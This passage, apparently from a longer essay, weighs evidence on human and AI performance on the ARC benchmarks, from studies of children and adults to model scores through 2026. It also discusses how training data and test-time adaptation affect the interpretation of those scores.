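Chollet told Patel that a five-year-old could get over half of the ARC puzzles right and that any smart person should reach 90 to 95% (11:42). Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of the claim about children in *Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?*. They considered the original ARC too hard for children and wrote two easier sets of eight puzzles, called KidsARC. The Simple set, for ages four to eight, uses three-by-three grids and ideas such as colour and position. The Concept set, for older children and adults, uses five-by-five grids and ideas such as inside and outside. Each puzzle has one worked example instead of the usual three or so.

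Visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam solved the puzzles on tablets, with 155 people taking the Simple set and 94 the Concept set. The youngest was three and the oldest 76. They had two practice puzzles and then one attempt at each item. The researchers gave the same items as text to more than forty language models and left out people and models that failed to answer more than two items. These were the average scores:

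| Group | Simple set | Concept set |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 3–5 | 17.2% | no score |
| Ages 6–8 | 49.8% | 56.2% |
| Ages 9–11 | 73.9% | 74.0% |
| Ages 12 and over | 80.4% | 64.8% |
| Language models | 33.2% | 11.9% |

On the easier set, the average model did almost twice as well as the youngest children. Children did better than the average model only from the age of six, and even those puzzles were much simpler than ARC's. The children worked in a noisy room, and the spoken instructions varied. Some parents helped, which if anything would have raised the children's scores. Having only one example may have lowered them, because it left some puzzles with more than one reasonable answer.

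The researchers also sorted the wrong answers by type. Young children and models both often copied one of the grids they were shown. Models were much more likely to merge the grids, for instance by colouring every cell that was coloured in any of them. People more often made what the researchers call concept errors, clearly understanding the idea but using the wrong colour or moving a cell too far. Models rarely made these errors.

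Two puzzles in the Concept set had two correct solutions, one based on inside and outside and the other on deleting certain rows or columns. Among correct answers, people used the first solution 115 times out of 141, and models used it once out of seven. This is the study's most direct evidence of a difference in priors, because both rules fit the example and the choice between them depends only on the solver's preference. However, seven correct answers are too few to say much about the models, and many of the people were adults.

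Young children do better with familiar things. In *KIVA*, Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) tested 42 children aged three to five with pictures of toys and household objects. Each child saw an object change in colour, size, number or orientation, answered questions about what had changed, and then chose which of three pictures showed the same change in a new object. The children did clearly better than chance, and they beat the best model, OpenAI's o1, on number and reflection. Ten other children took a harder version, in which the new object started in a different state from the first, for example at a different angle, so they had to separate the rule from its starting point. None of them did better than chance. ARC puzzles routinely require this separation, and the solver must also build the answer from a blank grid instead of choosing from three pictures.

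The evidence for adults is much better. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people recruited online, most of whom got five puzzles each from the 800 public ones. Within three attempts, they solved 76.2% of the easier training puzzles and 64.2% of the harder evaluation puzzles. On the first attempt, they solved 59.9% and 47.8%. About a quarter of the people given the harder puzzles left before finishing, so the evaluation score could be as low as 55.9% if all their missing answers count as wrong, or as high as 68.9% if they all count as right.

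Chollet's 85% figure for average people is therefore too high for the full public set. He was closer to the truth in calling the puzzles solvable. Only ten to twelve people tried each puzzle, yet 790 of the 800 were solved by at least one person.

No published study appears to support his figure for five-year-olds, and the available evidence suggests it is too high. On the Simple set, children aged three to five scored about a fifth as high as people aged twelve and over. If the same ratio held for the original puzzles, these children would solve about 16% of the training set. This estimate is crude because the age group includes three-year-olds and the original puzzles differ from the Simple set in several ways. But a five-year-old who got over half of the evaluation puzzles right on the first attempt would be doing better than the average adult.

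This weakens Chollet's most direct reply to Patel, which relied on a child with almost no schooling beating a heavily trained model. The people shown to do well on ARC are adults with decades of experience of school, games and screens. They had not practised on millions of ARC-like puzzles, so part of the reply still holds, but Patel can now attribute much more of their success to preparation.

The kind of preparation is harder to establish. Children's KidsARC scores rise steeply between the ages of four and ten, which could be because older children have seen and done more. But Karpathy suggested to Patel that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing on a schedule set by evolution. These scores fit either explanation, because older children have both more experience and more mature brains.

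## How to read a language model's ARC score

Patel asked whether a language model that reached 80% on ARC would put us on track for general intelligence. Chollet said it would depend on how the model did it (2:02). To apply that answer, a reader needs to know what a system trained on, whether that training prepared it specifically for the test, how it adapted to each puzzle, and what the attempt cost. Models have now passed 80% on all three versions of ARC, so most of the remaining disagreement is about these details.

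### What Chollet would have accepted

Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind about language models after "a critical mass of cases" in which a model met a truly novel task and adapted to it on the fly (2:59). He also ruled out training that tries to anticipate the test, because "with enough scale, you can always cheat" (39:21). He said someone could write hundreds of thousands of puzzles by hand and use a program to turn them into hundreds of millions of variations. The training set would then overlap with the hidden test, and the model could score well from memory.

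Chollet was happy for a model to write and run code while it solved a puzzle (1:27:36). He also allowed some training on ARC-like puzzles to teach core knowledge, though he thought tens of millions of puzzles were far more than anyone should need (1:29:58).

Outsiders can rarely check whether a commercial model meets these standards. The public puzzles are on GitHub, and Chollet assumed that models train on them (1:19:32). ARC Prize therefore scores commercial models on unpublished puzzles, which makes it hard to memorise the answers but doesn't stop developers from generating similar puzzles for training. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, mentions one sign that models have trained on ARC data. Some use the right colour names for the digits they receive, such as green for 3, even when the prompt doesn't mention colours.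 This doesn't necessarily mean they trained on the puzzle they are solving.

### Jack Cole's model and OpenAI's o3

Cole's model, which had 240 million parameters, broke one of Chollet's conditions by practising on millions of generated puzzles, but it met the other. Cole fine-tuned a copy of the model on each test puzzle's examples before it answered. Chollet said that with practice alone, the model's score fell from about 35% to 1 or 2% (13:25). Nobody in the interview said how it would have scored with fine-tuning alone. Patel suspected that Cole needed so many artificial puzzles only because his model was a thousand times smaller than the leading ones (1:16:26).

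OpenAI's o3 did much better six months later. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that o3 had scored 75.7% on unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at $4,500 a puzzle. Chollet had told Patel he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year.

OpenAI had trained o3 on about 300 of the public puzzles, far fewer than Cole's model had practised on. o3's weights stayed fixed during the test, and it adapted by reasoning at length in text before answering. OpenAI had developed this ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. In the announcement he wrote for ARC Prize, Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not encountered before, and argued that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not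 have produced the same result.

The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the May 2025 paper that introduced it. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde infers that models had learned to solve ARC puzzles and not to reason in general, since a general reasoner would have done well on both sets. ARC-AGI-2 is harder because its puzzles often chain several rules together, but people's scores drop much less. The adults LeGris and colleagues tested solved 64% of the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, and Vahdati and colleagues report an average individual score of 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The groups and rules were different, but that cannot explain a drop as steep as o3's.

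### Systems that start with almost nothing

The tiny network CompressARC is trained on no ARC data except the puzzle it is solving. Vakde's model is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It scores 44% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles after an hour and a half of training on one consumer graphics card. It has no pretraining on text or images, but Vakde trained it on public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a related collection, along with recoloured, rotated and mirrored copies. The training also included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not their answers.

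When Vakde trained on each puzzle separately, as CompressARC does, the score fell from 44% to 20%, so more than half of the original score depended on training across many ARC puzzles. Such training is probably legitimate by Chollet's standard, because the public training puzzles exist to show test-takers the core knowledge they need. But it gives the model more preparation for the test than the five-year-old in Chollet's comparison had.

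In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural networks. Their program searches for short rules that fit the examples. Hand-built detectors for core knowledge guide the search, so programmers supplied the priors that Patel attributes to evolution. The program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each.

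These systems are evidence against the explanation that models failed ARC in 2024 because they had too little pretraining. GPT-4o, which was trained on a large part of the internet, scored about 5% that year. Vakde's network was trained on no text and did far better, although on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Pretraining still seems to help a great deal on harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 87.22% on the same leaderboard with a pretrained language model of 176 billion parameters.

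### Patel's guess about vision

Patel already had some evidence against his forecast about multimodal models. A few nights before the interview, he and some friends gave ChatGPT a screenshot of a puzzle, and it missed the pattern (1:10:33).

*ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) provides a better test by treating the puzzles as pictures. It places each grid on a canvas and trains a standard image-processing network to turn the input picture into the output picture. The network trained only on ARC data, with further training on each test puzzle, and solved 60.4% of ARC-AGI-1, which the paper describes as close to average human performance.

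The input format also affected the score in Vakde's experiments. His network normally receives each cell's position in the grid. When he gave it only the cell's place in a single line, its score dropped from 44% to 24%. At least for a small network, format matters more than Chollet acknowledged when he answered Patel's complaint about digits.

The vision network had no pretraining on photographs or video, so its success doesn't show that models needed to see more of the world. Its designers built in the assumption that neighbouring cells belong together. Even that may not be enough, because *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that an ordinary image network failed most ARC tasks after training on a million examples of each. Patel was right that a sense of space matters, but the evidence doesn't support his idea that models have to get it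 from pretraining on images.

### Scores at the end of 2026

ARC-AGI-2 no longer separates the best models from people. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In the 2026 contest, where entries run offline on limited hardware, four teams passed 85% on the hidden puzzles. According to Faisal, the winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

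Frontier models scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, for only a few months. They scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 were still below 1% when the foundation studied 160 of their runs. The later scores in this table come from Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) for the first two models, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for the third, and Faisal for the rest.

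| Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves as it plays. The other setup also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies on equal terms. The other setup is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since a person doesn't forget her train of thought after every move.

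ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Its best standard run cost about $26,000, and its best run with preserved reasoning cost about $19,000. A standard run with less reasoning, at medium effort, cost more ($48,000) and scored only 38.6%, because the model took more actions to get through each game.

ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, while 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026) gives the average human score as 48%. These can both be true because a person who finishes a game slowly gets less than full marks.

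### What an action count leaves out

An action count leaves out everything the player learned before the game. That includes pretraining for a model, and childhood and whatever evolution passed on for a person. Measured by actions, GPT-6 Astra learns new games at least as efficiently as most people.

If pretraining counts as experience, the result reverses. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of Astra's training set, but Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in 2024. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a thirteen-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words. Llama 3's training data therefore contains more than a hundred thousand times as much language as the child has encountered, though the child has also spent years seeing and handling things.

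Anyone who marks Astra down for its pretraining faces Patel's objection in reverse and has to count the child's evolutionary history too. Chollet's supporters could reply to Patel in 2024 that only the child's performance on new puzzles mattered, and by the same rule only Astra's performance on new games matters now.

One good reason to treat the two histories differently is that a developer can anticipate ARC, whereas evolution could not. A model that has practised on thousands of similar games can take the same number of actions as one that has never played anything like them, but only the unpractised model shows much intelligence by Chollet's ratio, GD / (P + E). Outsiders can't tell which of the two Astra resembles.

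### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and adaptation

Patel's optimistic friends agreed with Chollet that pretraining alone was not enough. Patel described their view (54:18) that pretraining builds a library of representations, and that developers would then use reinforcement learning to encourage lines of reasoning that end in correct answers. They called this relatively straightforward and expected it within a couple of years. Chollet replied that it was the "very hard and unobvious part", and that adding data to a bigger memory was easy (55:37).

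The record since then supports Chollet on pretraining. GPT-3 scored zero on ARC in 2020, and GPT-4o, after four years of much larger training runs, scored only about 5%. Vakde notes that base models, which answer without extended reasoning, still score in the single digits on ARC-AGI-2. He attributes the higher scores of reasoning models to training after pretraining, probably with large amounts of synthetic ARC data. The gap between base and reasoning models is good evidence that the later training raised the scores. The use of synthetic data is a guess, although the models' knowledge of ARC's colours makes it more plausible.

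Adaptation during the test is easier to isolate. GPT-6 Astra had the same pretraining in both setups, but preserving its reasoning raised its best score by 37 points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better memory can't explain all the progress from Sol to Astra, because three times Sol's score of 7.8% is still far below Astra's score on the standard setup.

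A small experiment separates the effects of data and adaptation more clearly. *arc tiny transformer models* reports training a network with 50 million parameters on increasing amounts of data. Its score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0.75% after 100 million tokens to 9% after 3 billion, then slipped to 8.5% after 3.4 billion, so more data had stopped helping. After training on the test puzzles' examples and choosing among 128 candidate answers, the model that had scored 9% reached 47.75%. Part of that gain came from the extra candidates and a second permitted answer.

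Nobody outside the companies can divide the credit for the largest models' scores in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Reinforcement learning also makes reasoning during the test more useful, so their contributions are hard to separate even in principle.

Patel's friends were right about the method and the timing, since o3 appeared only six months after the interview. The method worked sooner than Chollet expected, but he was partly right that the winning systems would combine neural networks with a search for programs. In Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 system, several copies of a language model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another copy revises their answers. For the games, the agents record confirmed rules and discarded guesses in files, and their weights are never trained on the test games. Patel had asked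 about a similar approach in 2024, whether program synthesis would just mean giving a language model a code interpreter (1:26:39).

ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra also turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He also said that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

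### How Patel and Chollet have changed their views

A year after the interview, Patel sounded more like Chollet when he argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that language models do not get better with practice on the job as people do, and that this would delay their economic effects. He changed his mind again in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics, where models have solved problems whose answers were not in any training set.

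Chollet has moved in the same direction, though he is still concerned about labs preparing for the test. In a February 2026 post quoted by a Hacker News user, he expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and said scores would rise quickly if the big labs targeted the test directly "like they did for ARC-2". GPT-6 Astra took about half that time. In September, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and Pixel Magazine reports that he brought forward his forecast for AGI.

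Faisal reports that Chollet's foundation plans to release another test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.
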